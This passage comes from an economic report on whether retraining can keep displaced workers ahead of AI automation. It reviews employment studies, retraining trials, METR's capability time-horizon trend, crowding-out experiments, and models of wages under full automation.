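where *N*ⱼ is the number of people in occupation *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar its skills are to those of occupation *i*, and *g*ⱼ is its official forecast growth. Nothing in the formula allows for whether AI could also do job *j*. Web developers score 97 for capacity overall, but if they lost their jobs to AI, several of the occupations with the most similar skills might be in trouble too. Insurance claims clerk, the job that helped put paralegals at the top of the retrainability index, scores 30 for capacity and is itself among the most exposed occupations.

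### Whether AI is already costing jobs

American data up to mid-2026 show no general wave of layoffs caused by AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

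Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The exposed group is 19 percent smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with young workers in the other occupations, and a year earlier this gap was 15 percent. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 percent.

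The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers. This pattern would be expected if AI caused the losses, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it did. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9.

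Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that it had risen more in these occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. They were not losing jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that the Economic Innovation Group (2025) found a smaller rise in exposed occupations. It also describes a study that found job adverts had fallen more steeply in exposed occupations, but the fall began earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

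The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

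Employment can fall in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. A graduate who cannot get a junior programming job may work in a shop instead, and would then not count as unemployed. The national surveys are also much smaller than the payroll sample, so they could miss a change confined to one age group. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a weaker version of their payroll pattern in those surveys, which suggests that firms in the payroll sample may not be typical.

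Layoffs from jobs exposed to AI are starting to show up among some graduates. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but it did find a rise among college-educated workers in those occupations. In the lab's announcement of the results, co-author Hyman pointed to the Bay Area and technology-heavy industries.

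Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports Goldman Sachs figures of about 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. That is far fewer than the 3.3 million Americans who lost long-held jobs in 2023–25 alone, and some companies may blame AI because it makes them look better than admitting that sales fell.

Slower hiring affects anyone who loses an exposed job, whatever the reason. In the years Hyman and colleagues studied, many of the matched workers who did not retrain could go back to work as clerks or cashiers. If those openings become scarce, workers who do not retrain will do worse, and the measured gain from retraining could grow even if trainees earn no more than before. The larger gain would then reflect worse prospects in the old occupation.

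### What employers do about retraining

Hyman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that firms adopting AI were retraining staff faster than they were changing the size of their workforce. This fits the payroll data, in which experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. Workers seem to want training. In a Danish survey of people in occupations highly exposed to ChatGPT, 43 percent named the need for training as the biggest barrier to using it.

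College graduates and high earners are more likely to get practice using AI at work. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 39 percent of employed Americans in its survey had used AI tools in their jobs within the previous year. The share was 59 percent among college graduates and 23 percent among everyone else. It ranged from 16 percent among people earning under $50,000 to 66 percent among those earning over $200,000. Many of the clerks with little capacity to adapt are in the group that gets the least practice.

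Company training also tends to have a narrower aim than public retraining. A firm has reason to teach a payroll clerk to check the software's work, but little reason to teach her a trade she would practise elsewhere. The training may make her more productive without making her harder to replace, and the firm may need fewer clerks once each can do more. Company training cannot reach young people whom employers never hire.

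### When training leads to exposed jobs

Several of the programmes with the largest gains trained people for jobs where AI can now do much of the work: Per Scholas for IT support, Year Up for IT, finance and office jobs, and the Danish degrees for desk work. In Manning and Aguirre's ratings, an occupation counts as highly exposed to AI at 46 percent or more. Software testers are at 60 percent, web developers at 64 percent and information security analysts at 54 percent. Administrative support occupations average about 53 percent, the highest of any major group.

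The trials are sound evidence of how those programmes affected participants, most of whom trained well before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence of how the same courses would affect someone enrolling today. Per Scholas raised earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid occupations. If AI lowers pay or reduces openings in IT support, that gain could shrink however well Per Scholas teaches. Trainees might still earn more than the control group, since AI may also affect the jobs that group takes, but both groups could earn less than trainees did in 2015.

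These programmes also fill entry-level jobs, and hiring for those jobs has slowed in occupations exposed to AI. Year Up looks most at risk, because its participants are 18 to 24 and depend on companies that want interns for office work. Nobody has yet measured whether its recent graduates do as well as earlier ones.

Retraining people for jobs that are highly exposed to AI may still be worthwhile. Manning and Aguirre place computer support specialists among the exposed workers who are well able to adapt, and some IT jobs may grow as companies install more AI. Per Scholas has changed its courses before, when employers stopped wanting people who could refurbish computers. But a programme that trains for one industry must notice such a change in time, and its earlier graduates have already spent 15 weeks learning the old skills.

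Workers could instead train for jobs less exposed to AI, but trials of the courses that lead to those jobs are less encouraging. Project QUEST's gains in health care lasted, but its students first had to spend a long time at college. The WorkAdvance courses in transport and manufacturing in Oklahoma had almost no lasting effect. Hyman and colleagues found larger gains for people who trained for less exposed jobs, but they used matched comparisons rather than a trial and covered only the nine months after people left their programmes.

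## Whether retraining can keep pace with AI

A worker who retrains has to learn that her old job is going, enrol, study and find new work before higher pay can begin to make up for the cost of the training. If AI takes over the new job before she has recovered that cost, she would have been better off without the course.

The most detailed record of these steps comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *Characteristics of Trainees and Training Programs*, Berk (2012) analysed interviews with 2,228 people in the scheme, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006.

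### From losing a job to recovering the cost

Many workers get little warning before they lose a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 45 percent of Americans who lost long-held jobs in 2023–25 had received written notice. The share was 58 percent for people whose plant or company closed or moved, and 42 percent for people whose employer abolished their position, which is probably the more common form of layoff when software takes over office work. Notice alone seems to do little, since people who received it were about as likely to be back in work by January 2026 as people who did not. Young people whom firms no longer hire as clerks get no notice, because they have no job to lose.

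Enrolling takes months. A petition for a plant can come up to a year after the layoff, and investigators typically take up to 60 days to decide on it, according to Hyman. Berk found that workers then waited a median of another 16 weeks between becoming eligible and starting their first course. Congress tried to shorten the wait in 2002 by setting deadlines for starting training, but state officials thought these made no difference. Most states waived them so that workers could keep a tax credit for health insurance.

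Most college courses in the scheme also began in January, August or September, so a worker who was ready in October usually had to wait until January. Older workers took longer to enrol. People with little schooling started remedial classes quickly but took much longer to start a trade course. GAO's *Economic Adjustment Assistance* (2020) warned that displaced workers who qualify for federal help may have trouble using it.

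The median course lasted 11 months. Courses for transport jobs took about six weeks, while those for health-care practitioners and repair workers took more than 11 months. About a third of the trainees were still studying when interviewed, an average of 28 months after claiming unemployment benefits. Per Scholas's 15-week course is therefore unusually short, and the three- to four-year Danish degrees are unusually long.

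The length of the job search after a course is harder to measure. In January 2026, 18 percent of the long-tenured workers displaced in the previous three years were still looking for work, but that figure includes both people who had trained and people who had not. Programmes that introduce their graduates to employers probably shorten the search. Classroom courses alone may not, since most people who trained for a particular occupation in the trial of the 1998 programme did not find work in it.

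Recovering the cost of retraining takes longest. According to the Department of Labor's summary of the 2012 study of the trade scheme, participants did worse than the comparison group for the first two years. In the fourth year they worked about as many weeks or slightly more, but they earned either $3,300 less or about the same, depending on the comparison group, so the average participant had recovered none of the cost four years after losing their job. The recession explains some of this, but the Germans who took two-year courses in the 1990s also needed about four years to pull ahead, and Project QUEST probably didn't cover its costs until about the ninth year.

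### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A curve fitted to the results gives a model's chance of success at each task length, and the model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, and the AI itself is usually several times faster.

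The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The table compares that pace with the length of a course. Its last column uses METR's (2026) slower rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months.

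| Time spent | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in AI's time horizon | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-week course | 3.5 | 1 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 16-week wait and 11-month course | 15 | 4 | 17 times | 4 times |
| Two-year course | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times | 11 times |
| Three-year degree | 36 | 10 | 1,000 times | 35 times |

A thousand times 27 hours is more than 13 years of full-time work, and nobody has a clear idea what success on a task that long would mean. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the researchers behind the measure points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months depend on working with others.

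Based on the long-run trend, METR's researchers had expected AI to reach tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, in 2030. If the task length AI can handle starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach that point around September 2027, before someone who began an 11-month course in November 2026 had finished it.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

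Successive doublings in the length of tasks AI can do may also not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That is little comfort now, because the best models passed the easier stretch, which ends at about 30 minutes, long ago.

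### Why occupations do not disappear at that speed

An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the firm, whereas an experienced payroll clerk knows, for example, which manager always sends in the overtime late. Most jobs also involve other people, and much of the work has no result that a computer can score.

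Succeeding half the time is not good enough for many employers. The January note estimates that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes matter and are hard to spot. It also says that doubling the horizon does not double how much AI can automate. The AI may need help half as often, but its failures are more complicated and take people longer to fix.

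AI is also much weaker outside software. According to the same note, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer through its screen, as a person would, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee. But METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains. If the 3.6-month doubling time applied there too, AI would close a hundredfold gap in two years, which is as long as many community-college courses.

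It is doubtful that this rate applies elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's latest tests, which included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of payroll is more like programming, because a wrong total is easy to detect.

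Real work inside AI companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Critics object that some of the companies' real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead.

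Even if the 33-fold gap is real, it is only five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This finding matters more to someone choosing a course, because if the slower growth continues, workers have considerably longer than the table suggests.

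Firms also take time to act on what AI can do. To replace a payroll clerk, a company has to move its records to the new system, check the results against the old one, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. According to the payroll data, total employment in the most exposed American occupations has kept growing since late 2022, even though AI has improved greatly. This may be because firms adopt AI slowly, or because AI can't yet do whole jobs. Either way, clerks and accountants have had more time to retrain than METR's chart alone would suggest.

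They may not keep that advantage. The *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, shows that employers cited AI for 116,175 job cuts between January and August, about 22 percent of the total and more than any other reason. Some employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But rivals can copy a system faster once one company has shown that it works, and AI can increasingly install AI systems itself.

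### How long a skill has to last

Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by *g* dollars a year at first, and the gain then falls evenly to zero over *T* years. The total gain is the area of a triangle with height *g* and base *T*:

total gain = *gT*/2

The course breaks even when this equals its cost *C*, which includes wages lost while studying, so the skill has to keep some value for 2*C*/*g* years. The next table uses invented figures for a course that costs $30,000 and raises pay by $10,000 in the first year, ignoring interest.

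| Years until the gain reaches zero | Total extra pay | Result after the $30,000 cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 loss |
| 6 | $30,000 | Breaks even |
| 10 | $50,000 | $20,000 gain |

The worker would have recovered the cost in three years if the gain had stayed at $10,000 a year, but because it shrinks, she needs six. The ten-year case resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, where workers gained about $50,000 in total before the yearly gain ran out. The gain from Per Scholas also seems to have faded after about eight years.

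Delay makes matters worse, because a skill can lose value while the worker is still learning it. Suppose its value starts to fall on the day she chooses the course, and she starts the new job *D* years later. The total is then

*g*(*T* − *D*)²/2*T*

If the skill lasts ten years from the day she chooses it (*T* = 10) and the delay is six months, she gains about $45,000 before subtracting the cost of the course. With a two-year delay, she gains $32,000, barely more than the course cost. If the skill lasts only six years, a two-year delay reduces her gain to about $13,000, and she loses more than half of what the course cost.

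Cheap courses are safer, but they can still fail to recover their cost. The 15-week course in the earlier example cost about $18,400, including $10,400 in lost pay for the worker. A steady gain of $5,000 a year covered that in under four years. If the gain instead shrinks evenly to zero, the skill has to keep some value for more than seven years to cover the cost. The worker does better than the funder, since she recovers her lost pay if the skill lasts a little over four years.

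Slow adoption gives a retrained worker more time to earn back the cost of her course. Suppose AI becomes able to do her new job two years after she starts it. She loses money on the $30,000 course if firms replace people at once, but about breaks even if they take another four years.

### Choosing an occupation that will last

A worker who waits 16 weeks, studies for 11 months and needs six years to recover the cost has to choose an occupation that will still offer good wages more than seven years later. Workers have often chosen badly. Some trainees became transcribing-machine operators in the 2000s, and Hyman found that men's clothing workers who had just lost their jobs to foreign competition frequently retrained as sewing-machine operators. Commercial aircraft workers often became air-conditioning mechanics or medical assistants, which look like better choices today. Berk found that almost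 half of the people who lost office jobs and trained for an occupation chose office work again.

Experts also have trouble predicting when automation will affect jobs. Hyman cites a 2016 forecast by the White House's economic advisers that 1.3 million lorry drivers would have to compete with self-driving vehicles by 2026. Yet lorry driving was one of the most common jobs for customer service representatives to move into after retraining between 2012 and 2023, and courses for less exposed jobs like it were among those with the largest gains. Someone who had avoided lorry driving in 2016 because of the forecast would have missed years of work.

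Forecasts of AI itself can look wrong within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which makes her original guess look fairly good, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

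Longer-range forecasts vary far more. METR's January note describes a well-known model of AI progress in which changing one uncertain number moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully replace programmers from 2028 to 2050. Someone starting a three-year computing degree would do badly if that AI arrived in 2028 and well if it arrived in 2050.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes broad forecasts of demand for each occupation. Jacobs suggests that AI developers work with governments on more detailed ones, using tests of what AI can do, records of how people use it, job adverts and employer surveys. This would probably improve guesses about which occupations AI will affect, but it would help less with guesses about when, because that also depends on how quickly thousands of firms change how they work.

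Raimondo wants employers to help design courses because they know what they need now. Their vacancies are a good guide to demand over the next few months but not over the next seven years, so they are more useful for planning a six-week driving course than a degree. A worker who needs a long course would do better to choose a skill that several kinds of employer want, so that she can move if one kind stops hiring.

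### Could AI make training faster?

AI tutors might shorten retraining courses. A class moves at one speed, but a tutor could let a former bookkeeper skip the arithmetic she already knows and give a former machine operator more time on it. It is uncertain how much time this would save people who have been out of school for decades.

People who need remedial classes before they can start learning a trade might save the most time. Berk found that courses for a high-school equivalency certificate lasted about 12 months, longer than the median course in the trade scheme, and they mostly teach reading, writing and maths.

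An AI tutor would do less for the parts of a course that consist of practice. It can explain how to take blood, but nursing students still have to spend time with patients, and Year Up's trainees spend half their year as interns.

Faster teaching would still help. If AI halved the 11-month course and nothing else changed, a worker would finish about nine months after becoming eligible instead of 15. She would also lose less pay. In the invented example, if $20,000 of the $30,000 cost is lost wages, halving the course cuts the cost to $20,000, and the skill has to last four years instead of six to recover it.

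AI could also shorten the wait before a course. An online course can start in any week, while a college class starts two or three times a year. But Jacobs notes that almost 80 percent of training under the main American programme is entirely in person and only 7 percent is entirely online. Early online courses mostly put classroom lectures on a screen, and the results were disappointing.

AI tutors are likely to help most with skills they can perform and check themselves, such as mathematics, bookkeeping or programming. Employers are likely to need people least for those skills. Hands-on courses that lead to jobs less exposed to AI would speed up least.

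## Whether there will be enough work to retrain for

Retraining can raise one worker's pay without adding a job to the economy. The payroll clerk from the first section gains by moving to a dental clinic, but the clinic might otherwise have hired someone else. If a million people retrain, the number who end up better off depends on how many workers employers want, and advanced AI could raise or lower that demand.

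### One trainee's gain can be another worker's loss

Suppose a town has 200 people looking for work and 100 vacancies, so half of the people will find a job. A college then picks 50 of the 200 at random and trains them. Employers like the certificate and hire 40 of the 50, which leaves 60 vacancies for the other 150 people.

| | People | In work without the course | In work with the course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
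| Trainees | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 150 | 75 | 60 |
| Whole town | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A trial would overstate the benefit of the course because the trainees and the control group compete for the same vacancies. It would find 80 percent of the trainees in work and 40 percent of the control group, so the course would appear to have doubled people's chances. But the town has exactly as many people in work as it would have had anyway. Half of the control group would have found jobs if the course had never run, and the trainees' success pushed that share down to 40 percent. A larger trial in the same town would have the same problem.

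The gain also shrinks as the course grows. If the college trained all 200 people, employers would still hire only 100 of them.

Real towns are less rigid than this. If ten of the vacancies are for nurses and nobody in town is qualified, training ten nurses puts ten more people in work. Firms may also expand once they can find good staff. Conventional models of job search predict that employers will create enough jobs to offset the extra competition, so that nobody loses out. Testing that prediction requires comparing whole towns.

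Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested in France whether helping some job seekers find work takes jobs from others. Katz and colleagues cite this experiment. The government had hired private agencies to help young graduates who had gone at least six months without steady work. One lottery decided what share of these graduates would get help in each of 235 local job markets: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them. Another lottery chose the individuals. The researchers could then compare graduates who got no help in markets where others did with graduates in markets where nobody did.

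Among graduates who were unemployed at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely than others in the same town to have a long-term job eight months later. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in towns without the programme. After a year, the advantage of being offered help had disappeared. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who took up the help, 36 found long-term jobs within eight months because of it, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated graduates around them missed out on one. A trial that compared graduates only within the same towns would have given an estimate of 57 jobs gained.

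The figure of 48 is uncertain, and the programme's true net effect could be zero or slightly positive. If crowding out caused the loss to other graduates, the loss should have grown with the share of people helped. It did not, though the trial may have been too small to detect that pattern. The loss was clearest where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, puts it at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets, and Crépon and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero elsewhere.

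A similar two-stage trial in Sweden had somewhat better results. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, studied newly unemployed people at 72 job centres. Those given extra meetings with a caseworker, who pointed them to suitable vacancies, left unemployment at a 4.6 percent higher rate. The rate fell by 3.8 percent for people at the same centres who did not get the meetings, and by more where openings were scarce. However, local employers seemed to advertise more jobs, and a simulation based on the trial suggests that offering the meetings to everyone would cut the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. In the version published in 2025, Cheung and colleagues say that whether the meetings help overall depends on how firms react and where the losses occur. Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects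 of Job Search Assistance*, concluded that expanding a Danish programme for the unemployed would leave the country worse off, although the usual cost-benefit calculation favoured it.

All three programmes mainly helped people look for work. Training might crowd out fewer people, because a trainee with a scarce skill can fill a job that would otherwise stay empty. The most direct evidence on retraining comes from French courses, whose average effect on employment fell as the share of trained job seekers in a local market rose (Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg, 2010, *Treatment Evaluation in the Case of Interactions within Markets*). This evidence is weaker than that from the two-stage trials because the numbers trained in each area were not set at random.

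Some training may create jobs. Most American states give firms grants to train their own workers. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) found that firms that got the grants kept growing for some time and then advertised for less skilled people. The firms may have taken some of that growth from competitors, but it still suggests that a shortage of skills was holding them back.

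Crowding out is therefore worst when many people are out of work and vacancies are few, as would happen after a wave of layoffs caused by AI. A programme that did well in a trial with a few hundred people in a tight job market could do much less for a whole country in a slump. Over several years, though, the number of vacancies can change, and how much work employers want people to do then matters more.

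### How automation removes work and creates it

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, developed by David Autor, Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and firms give each task to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. Automation takes some tasks away from people, but it also makes the product cheaper. If customers then buy more of it, employers need more people for the tasks that remain.

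Suppose an accounting firm has 100 small-business clients and charges each $400 for its annual accounts, which take ten hours of work at $40 an hour. The firm needs 1,000 hours of work a year. Then software takes over six of the ten hours, and the firm passes the savings on to its clients. The client numbers are invented.

| | Price of a set of accounts | Clients | Hours of human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
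| Before the software | $400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Software costs $10 a set, many new clients | $170 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Software costs $10 a set, some new clients | $170 | 180 | 720 |
| Software costs $230 a set | $390 | 102 | 408 |

With cheap software, the firm needs 250 clients to keep everyone as busy as before. With expensive software, its staff still do 60 percent less work per client, but the firm saves almost no money, so it gains hardly any new clients. The bottom row resembles Ben Jones's nightmare of mediocre AI. Even when the firm needs fewer people, its clients have money left over to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

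*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) points out that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers over far greater distances, but the number of pilots grew because many more people flew.

Technology also creates new tasks. According to Brynjolfsson, 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and the median hourly wage has risen more than tenfold since 1820. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates everything his neighbours do, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. The Greeks would have a life of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and people did the work of producing them.

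The historical record is the best reason to expect new jobs, but it covers eight decades, long enough for new generations to enter occupations their parents had never heard of. It provides little evidence on whether displaced workers got those jobs themselves. Brynjolfsson also warns that newer technologies differ from the ones that mattered in the past.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why the pattern might not continue. They argue that a new job combines old abilities in a new way. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to decide what she wants, write a request, read and judge the answer, and perhaps try again, all of which people could do long before AI systems existed. If AI already has every ability a new job requires, it can do the job as soon as it appears. So far, new occupations have gone to people because machines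 lacked some of the abilities they needed. If AI gains all of those abilities, the fact that 60 percent of today's jobs are new does not guarantee that people will do tomorrow's new jobs.

### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage could keep people in work even if AI were better at everything, as in the earlier example of bookkeeping and drug design, but it also limits what they can earn.

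| | Sets of accounts in an hour | Chemical analyses in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer cluster | 20 | 100 |
| Bookkeeper | 1 | 1 |

If an analysis sells for $10, the cluster can earn $1,000 an hour by doing analyses. In that hour it could instead do twenty sets of accounts, so each set costs $50 in lost revenue. A firm would therefore rather pay a bookkeeper up to $50 per set, even though the cluster is twenty times faster. The bookkeeper gains too, since she could earn only $10 an hour doing analyses.

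Now suppose companies build so many data centres that an hour on the cluster costs only $100. A set of accounts takes as much computing as before, but that computing now costs $5. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage in accounts, and she can still find work, but nobody need pay her more than $5 an hour for it. The general rule is

highest hourly wage = computing needed to do an hour of the person's work × price of computing

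In the example, a twentieth of an hour on the cluster costs $5 at $100 an hour. More chips lower the price of computing, and better software lowers the amount needed. If the software also became five times more efficient, the ceiling would drop to $1.

A lower ceiling on dollar wages does not always make people poorer. If AI also makes most of what the bookkeeper buys far cheaper, her $5 might buy more than $50 did. Rent is the obvious risk, since AI cannot make more land in the middle of a city.

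Comparative advantage would protect wages better if AI left some kinds of work entirely to people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), the Yale economist whose forecast Fortune described, explains why AI might not. When a very large country trades with a small one, it often produces both goods itself, and its own costs then set the prices the small country gets. An economy full of AI would be like the large country. People could still sell it their work, but only at the price at which AI could do the same work. In a podcast, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin compare the situation to people trading with ants. People might pay ants to do something, because human time is valuable, but they wouldn't necessarily pay much.

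### What could keep the ceiling high

Computing may stay scarce. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at roughly 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On the lower estimate, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does for the same work, human work would be worth a great deal for a long time. But AI often needs far less. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer can do a sum in one operation, while the brain uses the equivalent of billions. The ceiling on the value of human work is therefore almost zero for payroll arithmetic and much higher for walking across rough ground, which takes machines a great deal of computing.

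Chips are also improving more slowly than they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, report that the yearly gain in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–13. Better software has made up for much of this. They report that software improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as 22,000 times more computing would have done. They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computers for decades at many image-recognition tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year. That estimate is for computer-vision systems, and general-purpose AI may spread its costs across more firms.

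In physical work, the cost of a robot limits what people can earn for the same job. Suppose a $90,000 robot could do a warehouse worker's job and ran for 6,000 hours a year for three years. It would cost $5 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it needed a technician beside it half the time, or could do only a third of the job, people would keep most of their economic value. A worker who retrains for physical work is betting that such robots will arrive late or stay expensive.

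AI puts no ceiling on pay for bottleneck tasks, which it can't yet do at any price. A nurse who spends half of each hour on paperwork and half with a patient could see twice as many patients if software took over the paperwork, and a clinic could afford to pay her more. If robots could later do the other half of her job, her pay would fall to what the robots cost. Automation can therefore raise a worker's wage several times and then cut it sharply when it takes over her last remaining task.

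Some jobs might survive permanently because customers prefer people. Restrepo doubts this, arguing that enough computing can make up for the "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could see an AI that never tires and knows them perfectly. Thompson and colleagues disagree, at least about sport, where people pay to watch human athletes struggle. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, that a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. In their model, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible if there were enough of these jobs.

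The number of jobs that people want humans to do matters as much as whether such jobs exist. Even if nobody wants to watch a robot play football, a league can employ only so many footballers. If millions of displaced workers turned to this kind of work, they would drive down the pay for it across the economy.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh combine several of these forces in one mathematical model. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. As technology advances, machines can do tasks that need more and more computing. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. People save part of their income, which pays for more machines, including computers. In the model, all workers are alike.

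In the model, automation takes tasks from people and tends to pull wages down, while the growing stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and pushes wages up. Wages can rise forever if a large enough supply of very hard tasks always remains, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
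| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise steadily, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse early, then recover from around year nine |

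In this model, the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose imply a wage of about 1.4 units, which falls by nearly two-thirds to 0.5 when wages collapse. A worker then earns the same as a machine of the same capacity. In the 20-year scenario, the economy then grows by 18 percent a year while the labour share falls sharply, as Korinek's shorter paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), explains.

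The burst of automation is the scenario closest to current worries about office work. Machines take over so many tasks so fast that workers crowd into the few that are left, before the economy has built enough machines to make those workers scarce again. As a result, people could suffer years of very low wages even if AI never learned to do everything.

Speed has a surprising effect on wages in the long run. If machines can never do some tasks, the model's formulas give these wage growth rates, using the same values as the simulations.

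| Share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages |
| --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 2 percent a year |
| 5 percent | 10 percent a year |
| 9 percent | 18 percent a year |
| 15 percent | 6 percent a year |
| More than 18 percent | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 percent a year, because plenty of capital is available to put to use. Above that rate, saving cannot supply capital fast enough. The 9 percent figure is not a forecast, because it depends on assumptions about saving and about how well one task can substitute for another. But the pattern suggests that fast automation and rising wages are compatible, within limits.

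The outlook gets worse if the economy also needs something that nobody can produce more of, such as land or certain minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a tenth of national income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years. After 25 years, workers had lost their scarcity value, even though machines still could not do many tasks. But if AI also speeds up scientific research, the resulting productivity gains can raise wages.

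### Restrepo's model

Restrepo assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary.

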